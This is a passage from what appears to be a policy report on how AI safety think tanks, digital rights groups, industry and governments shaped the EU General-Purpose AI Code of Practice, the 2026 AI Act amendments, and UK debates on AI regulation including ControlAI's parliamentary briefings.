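Both complaints can be accurate, because Google was counting participants and the campaign groups were looking at access. The developers made up less than a tenth of the organisations but could discuss a clause directly with the people writing it. That gives far more influence than a majority in a meeting where nobody can speak. Such workshops can be defended, since the drafters needed to know what developers can measure, but this does not explain why the other organisations did not receive the minutes.

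Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain said the process could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thought the Commission's attempt to be business-friendly was disproportionately helping large technology companies. The Commission denied that these companies had better access than others.

The dispute grew worse as the experts were finishing the text in private. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society claimed in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version. The article gives no evidence for this, though people in the working groups also told Torchio and Goodgeri that the Commission had become less open around the time of the third draft.

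The American government was also pressing for a weaker code. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the draft. So where the text moved towards the companies' positions, their workshops were only one possible reason.

Reporters Without Borders walked out. Other participants feared that staying lent legitimacy to a weak text, but that leaving would make it weaker. Staying was probably the better choice for AI safety organisations, since the final version kept outside evaluation. Reporters Without Borders had less to lose by leaving because it was mainly concerned about deepfakes and propaganda.

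### The complaint about consultants

The Commission paid two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting of the code. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the three contractors prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising gave them some power, since a request left out of a summary of hundreds of submissions may never reach the drafters.

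Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to companies that the code would affect. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, a partner of several model developers. CEPS counts Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can comment on its research priorities.

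In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the case of the two consultancies to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they argued the Commission's own rules required it to reject bidders with a vested commercial interest. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaign groups consulted, told them that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

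The complaint came too late to affect the drafting, because the final code appeared five weeks later. It also seems to have led to little since. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho named three ongoing inquiries about AI when she presented her annual report for 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. None of them concerned the consultants. She may have closed the case by then or never opened a formal inquiry.

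A complaint about the code's content got further. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes possible discrepancies between the code and the Act that a member of the European Parliament had pointed out, including one on reporting energy consumption. Ombudswoman Anjinho closed the inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). The Commission doesn't have to obey her, but anyone who wants the code to change can quote her at the code's next review, due by 2027.

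### Who signed and who refused

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed the code, even though Mistral had fought binding rules for models in 2023. Meta refused to sign, as it had announced it would in February 2025, five months before the final text. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's August 2026 list of more than 180 signatories is for a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

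A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act and show that its own methods meet the requirements equally well. The AI Office promised signatories a year's grace for models released after 2 August 2025 and more lenient treatment when it considers fines.

Because signing the code was voluntary, companies could bargain during the drafting, and the drafters had to offer terms they would accept. Meta and Google cast doubt on whether they would sign, and a civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without them. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission was underestimating its bargaining position, because it could approve the code as the official benchmark without any signatures, perhaps in a stricter version.

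They were right about the law, but the Commission had only a small staff and faced opposition from the American government, and a code that most of the leading developers had signed was much easier to enforce than one they all rejected. A think tank that wants a stricter code next time could try to persuade the signatories as well as the drafters. Once one large developer publicly accepts a measure, as Amodei did with outside evaluation, the others will find it harder to call that measure impossible.

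The meaning of the code is still open in places. In October 2026 the Commission published a legal study of how to interpret one of its commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles:

- risk oversight
- risk ownership
- support and monitoring
- assurance

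It includes a detailed checklist for assigning them, based on the code's text and purpose, related law, and practice in other safety-critical industries. Providers may treat such a checklist as the expected standard, so an organisation with expertise in risk management can still influence what the code requires in practice without changing its text.

### Technical standards

The code covers general-purpose models, while technical standards mainly concern high-risk systems such as recruitment software. A standard might specify how to test such a system for accuracy or what records to keep. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but if they follow one that the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume that they comply with the matching part of the law. Most companies will prefer that to inventing their own method.

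Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, send experts and vote on the results. A few European organisations, including some that represent consumers and workers, can take part without a vote.

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the committee and found that 55% of them, or about 79 people, represented companies or consultancies. That is a smaller majority than business has in Commission meetings on AI. It is also weak evidence of who prevails in the committee, because experts do much of the work in small groups, where one person who attends every meeting and brings draft wording can achieve a lot. But a company can afford to send such a person far more easily than a charity can.

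The main cost of working on standards is staff time. National standards bodies set their own fees, and some charge non-profits little or nothing, but the work can last for years and is largely meetings and comments on drafts. At KIRA's rate of around €50,000 per full-time post, one day a week would cost about €10,000 a year before fees and travel. Most think tanks could afford that, if they can find someone with the technical knowledge and patience. SaferAI is one of the few AI safety organisations that regularly work on standards.

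The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that date. In September 2025 Torchio and Goodgeri still expected the work to take up to three years. The delay strengthened the case for postponing most of the rules on high-risk systems. It also means organisations that missed the earlier rounds can still join.

The standards process is hard to follow from outside. On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission can set conditions for the work it requests, but CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules, so changes may take a while.

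### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now order providers of general-purpose models to correct problems and can fine those providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told the site he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. An order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

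The AI Office's first requests for information, in August, came in two sets, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*:

- Questions about safety and security went to developers of some of the most advanced models. They covered protection of the models, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluation.
- Questions about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

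The first set of requests is a good sign for the organisations that argued for outside evaluation, because the AI Office asked about it at the first opportunity. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to the news site Arab48. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that Virkkunen has not named the recipients. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

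Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. If a company's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, so it will need help. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and can draw on the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts. The Act also allows the Commission to appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

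Having a member on the AI Act's scientific panel is probably the best way for think tanks with technical staff to contribute to enforcement. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, which gives its members more influence than any open letter would. An organisation without a member can still send its evidence to someone on the panel.

The official complaint channels are less useful to think tanks than they first appear:

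| Channel | Who can use it | Does it cover the duties for general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation, but not anonymously | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, anonymously if they wish | Yes |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build their systems on another company's model | Yes |

A think tank that suspects a developer of skipping an outside evaluation cannot use the complaints tool, which does not cover that duty. It can write to the AI Office informally, but the office does not have to treat the letter as a complaint. An engineer at the developer would have a formal channel, as would a start-up that uses the developer's model. Think tanks that want to help with enforcement therefore need contacts among engineers and start-ups as well as officials, and should be able to explain to a potential whistleblower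 how the anonymous tool works.

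## Defending the AI Act when it was reopened, 2025 to 2026

Companies and governments began asking the EU to delay or loosen the AI Act before most of it had started to apply. Its supporters, who had spent four years getting rules into the law, now had to defend them. The Commission wanted changes, and the supporters' usual ally in Parliament, the left, was in a clear minority.

### From calls for a pause to a proposal

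In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause, which the Commission refused. That autumn the German government sent Brussels ten pages of requests about the EU's digital laws, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* reported that the country's digital ministry wanted a one-year delay and lighter duties for smaller companies. The ministry also wanted to abolish the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain users of high-risk systems must carry out.

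The best argument for a delay was that most high-risk duties would apply from August 2026, but the technical standards were still unfinished. Caroli (2026) notes in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that people across the debate considered this unworkable for industry. Anyone who opposed every delay had to explain what a manufacturer should do until the standards were ready.

The Commission seems to have decided late to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules. On 10 November Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft did not postpone the AI rules. The next day the Social Democrats in Parliament published a letter to Commissioner Virkkunen about the dangers of deregulation in the leaked draft, according to Agence Europe's *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms against European Commission’s desire*. The proposal of 19 November delayed the high-risk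 rules by up to 16 months, depending on when standards and other support became available, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025).

Germany had asked for a delay, and so had companies. The United States was also pressing the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application*. The public record doesn't show whose pressure mattered most in those nine days. The Commission presented the changes as minor.

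Critics also objected to how the Commission had chosen its amendments. It had collected specific "pain points" from stakeholders in workshops and turned them into technical changes, which Jean-Monnet-Saar, a site for European law, calls piecemeal. Most participants in the Commission's "reality check" workshops were companies, so most of the pain points were probably theirs.

### Five disputed points

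The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament voted on 26 March. According to Mondaq's comparison, both wanted fixed dates for the high-risk rules and restored a registration duty that the Commission had proposed to delete. They disagreed about AI literacy and, above all, about AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

| Disputed point | Commission's proposal | What industry wanted | What digital rights groups, unions and safety think tanks wanted | Final law |
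|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates for high-risk duties | When standards are ready, at most 16 months late | A quick delay, decided separately from the rest | Digital rights groups: prompt application | Fixed dates: December 2027, and August 2028 for AI in products |
| Registration of systems whose providers claim an exemption | Abolish it | Abolish it | Digital rights groups: keep it | Kept |
| AI in machinery and other regulated products | Keep it under the Act | Move it to the law on each product | Unions and consumer groups: keep it under the Act | Machinery moved; eleven other sectors stayed |
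| AI literacy of staff | Encouragement instead of a duty on companies | Workable obligations in general | Digital rights groups: no weakening of the Act in general | A weaker duty, with public support |
| General-purpose models | Developers' duties stay; AI Office supervises more systems built on the models | Concentrated on industrial AI instead | Safety think tanks: strict enforcement | Developers' duties stay; AI Office supervises more systems, with exceptions |

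The Council wanted to encourage AI literacy, while Parliament wanted to keep it a duty. The final text is closer to Parliament's position. Companies have to make an effort to train their staff but don't have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office now supervises general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, whose provider also developed the underlying model, but national authorities keep some areas, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. The 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk is still in the law.

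The Act's defenders kept the 2024 Act's registration duty but lost ground on its application dates, its coverage of machinery and its AI literacy duty. Compared with the Commission's proposal, they won back registration and part of the literacy duty but lost the coverage of machinery, which the Commission had not proposed to exempt.

### A €100 saving and the joint letter

The registration duty closes a gap in the Act. A provider whose system is on the high-risk list, such as a tool for sorting job applications, may decide that the system poses no significant risk and exempt it from the high-risk duties. Nobody has to approve that decision, but the provider must register the exemption in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to drop this registration duty.

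In a joint letter, reproduced in the European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators*, some 60 organisations and individuals urged Parliament and the governments to keep it. They included Access Now, European Digital Rights, Amnesty Tech and BEUC, the European consumer organisation. They argued that without the database, authorities could not see whether 3,000 providers had exempted themselves in one country and only six in another, and that responsible companies might lose business to competitors that opted out.

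The signatories' best evidence was the Commission staff's own estimate that registration took at most two and a half hours and cost about €100 per company. They asked why the EU should give up a safeguard to save so little. A small organisation can easily copy this tactic, since reading the staff document behind a proposal takes little effort and officials can hardly dismiss their own estimate.

eco, a German internet industry association, argued the opposite case. It thought that freeing exempted systems from registration would strengthen the Act's risk-based approach. That makes sense if providers assess their own systems correctly, but without the database outsiders have no simple way to check.

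It is hard to say how much the letter achieved. Both institutions restored the duty in March, as the signatories wanted, but to claim credit the signatories would have to show that their letter reached the negotiators before the drafts changed. The EU's data protection authorities had also called for stronger safeguards in January, and anyone who wanted the duty removed was unlikely to fight hard for a saving of €100.

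The duty may also have survived in a weaker form. In March, *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2026) warned that the compromise drafts let providers leave out key information when they registered an exemption. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026) reports that providers still have to register under the May agreement. The database's usefulness will depend on what they have to enter.

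### Where were the safety think tanks?

The signatories of the joint letter include digital rights groups, consumer bodies, trade unions and disability organisations. None of the AI safety think tanks described at the start signed it. This is only weak evidence that they did not defend the Act, because they may have done so in private meetings or memos. But digital rights groups clearly led the public defence of the Act on this point.

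The most likely reason is that the Omnibus mainly changed the rules for high-risk uses and left in place the duties of general-purpose model developers, which the think tanks care about most. Their public work in 2026, such as the open letter to the European Council, was on enforcement. An organisation with two or three people on EU policy can reasonably leave high-risk uses such as recruitment software to groups that know more about them.

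Some digital rights advocates also distrusted "longtermist" groups and had little reason to invite them, although the two camps had shared coalitions before.

Staying out would have been risky, because once the EU reopens a law, legislators can change parts that the Commission left alone, as they did with machinery. The same majority could have tried to change the general-purpose rules too. A think tank that wants digital rights groups to help if that happens would do well to support them first on issues such as registration.

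### The German government and industrial AI

Makers of machinery, medical devices and toys already had to follow EU product safety laws. The AI Act added duties where AI served as a safety component. Parliament, led on this by the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), wanted to take all twelve such sectors out of the Act's direct scope and add AI requirements to each product law later.

German industry had pressed for this. The Federation of German Industries, BDI, complained that the EU regulated industrial AI like a consumer application, causing double regulation and stalling investment. Siemens also called for an end to double regulation, and the industry groups Orgalim and DigitalEurope criticised overlapping rules, according to tportal's *Njemačka želi ublažiti AI pravila u EU-u, deset država upozorava na deregulaciju*, which relays a Politico report.

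After a summit on 19 March, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said there was a fairly extensive list of proposals from industry and start-ups, and promised a review of the whole Act (dts Nachrichtenagentur, *Merz will KI-Verordnung komplett auf den Prüfstand stellen*). A month later, at the Hannover Messe industrial fair, he promised to push to exempt industrial AI where possible from what he called a regulatory "straightjacket" (Rinke and Burger, 2026, *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*).

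The government's own account of its lobbying is unusually detailed. In a reply to the Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's federal states, Bundesregierung (2026) states that Germany had supplied its own wording throughout the negotiations. It wanted, among other things:

- safety checks that follow the existing procedures for each product
- clarification that simple statistical models, such as linear regression, are not AI systems under the Act
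- exceptions from the AI Office's central powers for security authorities
- no separate fundamental rights impact assessment

It insisted that none of this would reduce protection. The final law contains exceptions for law enforcement and border management. The Commission was still consulting on a template for the impact assessment in late 2026, so the assessment had survived.

Lawmakers from the Social Democratic Party (SPD), Merz's coalition partner, disagreed and urged Germany's members of the European Parliament to oppose exemptions for particular sectors, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*. They feared that exemptions would make the rules inconsistent and weaken consumer protection. They could not stop the chancellor from lobbying other leaders, but Parliament still had to approve any deal.

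Such splits have often led Germany to delay or abstain in Brussels, according to Ifri (2026), a French institute for international relations. Ifri adds that Merz's government introduced new ways to coordinate its European policy. In this case, though, Merz disregarded the SPD and lobbied both the Commission and other governments directly, by Caroli's account. The SPD's lawmakers were natural partners for advocates in Berlin, but their support was not enough to change what the chancellor did.

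### How ten governments held out, and partly gave way

Most governments were not convinced by the German plan at first. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain argued in a joint paper that it would deregulate rather than simplify. Greece, Portugal, Romania and Latvia supported them, according to diplomats. On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI.

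Spain's position shows that a government that complains about a rule may still want to keep it, so advocates need to read what it has actually asked for. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reported that in February Spain had joined Germany, France, Italy, Poland and five others in asking for clarity about how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law. Two months later, Spain opposed the German solution.

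Negotiations on 28 April collapsed after about twelve hours. Brando Benifei, who had co-led Parliament's work on the original Act, warned that moving the rules entirely into product laws would create "twelve separate compliance logics", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Michael McNamara, who negotiated for Parliament, conceded that the move could lead to deregulation, according to *Trilog-Verhandlungen über gelockerte KI-Regeln gescheitert* on the German site netzpolitik.org. The Greens accused the EPP of letting the talks fail to give Merz time to win over other governments.

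Whether or not that was the plan, he used the time well. According to Caroli, France and Italy came to support Germany's position. Heise online's *Wake-up call from industry* reported that the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published a letter warning of deindustrialisation shortly before the next round. The negotiators reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May that exempted only machinery.

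The voting rule helps to explain the compromise. Germany, France and Italy needed a fourth state to block a decision, as they had in 2023. The ten opponents were numerous enough, but their share of the EU's population, less than a third, was too small, so neither camp could be sure of blocking the other. Without an agreement by 2 August, the high-risk rules would have started to apply before the standards were finished, which almost nobody wanted.

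The evidence of Germany's influence is much better than the evidence for any think tank's influence on the Act. Germany stated its position early, the Council's text moved towards it, and people close to the talks describe the chancellor's contacts. But Germany got only one sector out of twelve, and it had Parliament's majority on its side. Caroli also took a side in the dispute by signing the joint letter on registration.

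Parliament had generally wanted stricter rules than the governments on data protection and in the 2023 talks on general-purpose AI, but in the 2026 negotiations on industrial AI, most governments defended the Act against Parliament. Organisations that relied on their old contacts in Parliament would have missed their best allies, who were in capitals such as Vienna, The Hague and Madrid.

The deadline also shaped the fight. In February, BDI (2026) had asked the EU to split the delay from the other amendments and pass it quickly. That would have suited the Act's defenders too, because nobody could then have used the approaching deadline to demand concessions on machinery.

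### The ban on intimate images

Parliament and the governments also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on "nudifier" systems, which can generate nude images of real people or remove their clothes in photos. They were responding to events in early 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, created millions of sexualised images of people without their consent within days, according to Köver. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material and applies from 2 December 2026.

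EU countries already had to make it a crime to share such images if they were likely to cause serious harm. The new ban targets the companies that supply the AI. In both institutions' March positions, it covered systems made for this purpose and systems with inadequate safeguards whose misuse was reasonably foreseeable. A general chatbot could therefore fall under the ban even if its developer never intended that use. AI safety groups had made a similar argument about foreseeable misuse since 2021.

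The April talks stalled partly over which body parts the ban should cover. Eva Lejla Podgoršek of AlgorithmWatch, a German digital rights group, worried that one of the few good proposals would be lost in the wider dispute. The final wording makes lack of consent the deciding factor, as experts had long demanded. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance still fears loopholes, because the ban protects only an "identifiable" person.

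The Grok scandal was the main reason a ban was considered, and there is little sign that it would have been considered otherwise. ChatGPT's release had similarly made the question of general-purpose AI hard to postpone. Advocates probably had more influence on the ban's wording, because they could offer a definition they had already worked out.

According to Caroli, the left in Parliament concentrated on securing the ban, which left the right free to pursue industry's demands. The left expected the Commission and the governments to stop the exemption for whole sectors, an expectation that nearly proved wrong when Germany won over France and Italy. An organisation that campaigned only for the ban would have achieved its goal and might not have noticed what legislators were trading for it.

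### Did the changes simplify anything?

The case for simplification is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. A machine builder may have to prove the same thing under two laws, which is harder for a small company to afford than for Siemens. VDMA, the German machinery association, argues that existing law already strictly regulates machine safety, including the use of AI. If so, duplicate paperwork adds cost without improving safety.

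Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation dispute this in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026). They argue that the machinery law currently has no equivalent to the AI Act's duties on data, cybersecurity and quality management. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. Without proper records, nobody could tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

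They also warn that these protections will remain unsettled until August 2028, the Commission's deadline for adding AI requirements to the machinery law. But the AI Act's duties for the other product sectors don't apply before then either. The exemption will therefore leave machinery with weaker protections only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules.

BEUC is more worried about a clause that it thinks could let the Commission exempt more AI systems from the Act without a new law. The Council describes a narrower power, which lets the Commission limit the Act's application where a product law already contains similar requirements for AI. Its scope in practice will depend on what the Commission accepts as similar, so advocates on either side who work on medical devices or toys have a reason to follow each decision.

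Others think the EU changed too little. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a critic of overregulation, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time", because a later deadline does not solve two problems. The first is that the same standards have to work for healthcare, policing and education, and she doubts that they can. The second is that too few of the bodies that check products are qualified to do so under several laws at once.

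Raposo also thinks rules that only well-resourced companies can follow don't protect fundamental rights better. This is her most persuasive point, and some campaigners partly agree. The Good Lobby, which signed the joint letter, warns that large companies are often best able to absorb compliance costs. Raposo and The Good Lobby both praise the new ban for dealing with a specific harm.

Raposo's criticism of the delay is a little too harsh. The extra time will spare companies from guessing what the law requires, provided the standards are ready by December 2027. If they aren't, she will have been right, and industry will have a good argument for another delay.

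Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that businesses found the EU's wider simplification programme slow, costly and complicated, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

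A dispute over a companion law, the Data Omnibus, had already begun. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on it on 21 October, and that the law would make it easier to train AI on personal data. Caroli expects it to have greater consequences for AI and fundamental rights than the AI Omnibus. The Data Omnibus has no deadline comparable to 2 August 2026, so both the Act's defenders and Germany have more time to find allies.

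## Persuading the British government and Parliament

An organisation that wants Britain to regulate advanced AI has to persuade the government, because Labour has had a majority in the House of Commons since July 2024 and ministers can pass almost any bill they introduce and usually stop one they dislike. The House of Lords can amend and delay bills, but the Commons can overrule it. The European Parliament defended binding duties for AI developers when three large governments wanted to drop them, but no institution in London could do the same against a determined prime minister.

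Britain also has no AI law to amend. Ministers have promised one for the most powerful models but have never published a draft, so advocates have to persuade the government to publish one before they can propose changes to its wording.

Britain has the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and employs more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. A think tank can therefore send a technical paper to officials who can judge it. But the institute gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with companies, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* explains, so a think tank can persuade its staff without getting a binding rule.

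A new prime minister can also change the government's priorities. Shortly before Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. Burnham then moved responsibility for the institute to his own office, according to Computer Weekly. By November he was calling AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency.

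Influence is harder to trace in London than in Brussels. There is no published draft to compare with a later version, and the British lobby register doesn't cover a think tank's own staff.

### Expert advice before the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the international summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament, describes it as the first body of its kind anywhere and does not credit any think tank with the idea. He says its jobs are to understand what the most advanced systems can do, to work with developers on security before release, and to base government policy on independent evidence.

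British researchers had asked for something similar two years earlier. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build the capacity to measure what AI systems can do. Whittlestone later led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. The centre's *Future Proof* (2021), a report on extreme risks, recommended that the government track progress in AI and bring in more technical experts.

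GovAI's best-known contribution was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July 2023, four months before the summit. The paper argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly in new models, and recommended risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny of a model's behaviour and monitoring afterwards. The new institute took up the recommendations on testing. The government left out the paper's proposals for making companies comply, since it set up the institute as a research body rather than a regulator.

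The organisations pass the first check for influence, because they held their positions before the summit. The government's decision also moved towards what they wanted. But there are several other explanations:

- ChatGPT had made AI a political subject everywhere by early 2023.
- The government announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023, and this taskforce became the institute. GovAI's July paper came too late to have caused it.
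- Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May.
- The Tony Blair Institute, a much larger think tank with close links to politicians, proposed a national laboratory for AI safety in June.

The 2021 papers could have influenced the taskforce, but their publication doesn't show that anyone in Downing Street read them. Most plausibly, researchers had worked out what such a body should do, and ChatGPT and the company heads made the prime minister want one. Testing this would require the advice that officials gave ministers in March and April 2023. If officials drew on the 2021 proposals for measuring AI systems, the researchers would have a good claim to part of the credit.

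The access that such experts gained later is better documented. Jade Leung, who had worked at GovAI and co-wrote the July paper, became the institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him, according to 10 Downing Street's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

AI companies can have close ties to government too. Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak prepare the summit, kept his post as chair of ARIA, a government research agency, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government how it had assessed the conflict of interest, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him sit out particular decisions. A think tank that relies on a few well-placed people is likely to face similar questions.

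### The Ada Lovelace Institute and public opinion

The Ada Lovelace Institute mostly works in public. It studies how AI affects people, compares its findings with existing law, and asks members of the public what they want. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), it argued that relying on existing regulators would leave large parts of the economy with little or no protection.

Its best-known figure comes from a survey with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In it, 88% of respondents said the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses serious risks, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. Most also thought the state, and not only private companies, should be responsible for AI safety.

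A position with that much support would almost certainly have won in the EU climate disputes that De Bruycker and Colli studied, but it hasn't won in Britain. It is easy to agree with a survey question about serious risks, and a minister can agree too without changing the law. The figure doesn't show how many people would vote differently because Britain has no AI law, which is what would worry a government.

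The research is useful to people already arguing for a law. In spring 2026, the Computer Weekly opinion piece *The upcoming King’s Speech* cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", and quoted the institute's director, Gaia Marcus, who warned that a wait-and-see policy becomes "whack-a-mole".

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights came to a similar conclusion after an inquiry with ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. On 14 September, its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wanted the government to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk. It also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are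 often less able to prevent harm. Advocates of duties for general-purpose models made much the same argument about the AI Act in 2022.

The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress. Its examples included police face scanning, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action. Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* reported that expert witnesses had told the committee that the government's approach would not protect people's rights. The recommendation therefore had broad support among the experts the committee heard, and crediting it to one research institute would be a mistake.

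The committee's bill is also quite different from the one that most AI safety think tanks want. The government originally planned a narrow law on the most powerful models. In a hearing transcript published by UK Parliament, a witness complained that its scope was "tomorrow's models, not today's" and that it would do little about systems such as ChatGPT. For an organisation concerned with extreme risks, such a law would have been a large success. Groups focused on extreme risks and groups focused on current systems could agree in Brussels because the AI Act was long enough to include both sets of rules. In London, a government with little time for AI legislation may have to choose between them.

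### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI contacts as many legislators as possible, briefs them one by one about the risk of human extinction, and asks them to support its campaign in public. It also offers tools that help ordinary people write to politicians and journalists. By its own count, it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians since November 2024, as well as the prime minister's office.

The number of public supporters passed 100 in December 2025, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, which cited an article in The Guardian. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on an effective altruism forum, gives the latest dated count, 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The roughly 46 supporters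 in the Commons would be 7% of its members.

ControlAI gathered 125 signatures, which is a lot for a small organisation that began with hardly any contacts. It held about 150 briefings, but comparing the two numbers probably overstates how persuasive the briefings were, because politicians who accept such a meeting are more likely to agree already, and some may have signed without one. The evaluation compares ControlAI with other British campaigns that sought endorsements from individual politicians. It deliberately leaves out the organisation's work with ministers, civil servants and the press, so it can't show whether the signatures changed government policy.

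The supporters endorsed a fairly moderate position. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that specialised AI boosts growth, innovation and public services, but that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. The signatories want Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". This wording was clever because a Labour politician who signed it would only be asking the government to keep its word. The supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative AI minister, and Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister.

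Signing that statement did not mean supporting a ban, which ControlAI asked for later. The two lists of names should not be added together.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a similar ban in the United States Congress, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described their proposal as part of the same growing movement.

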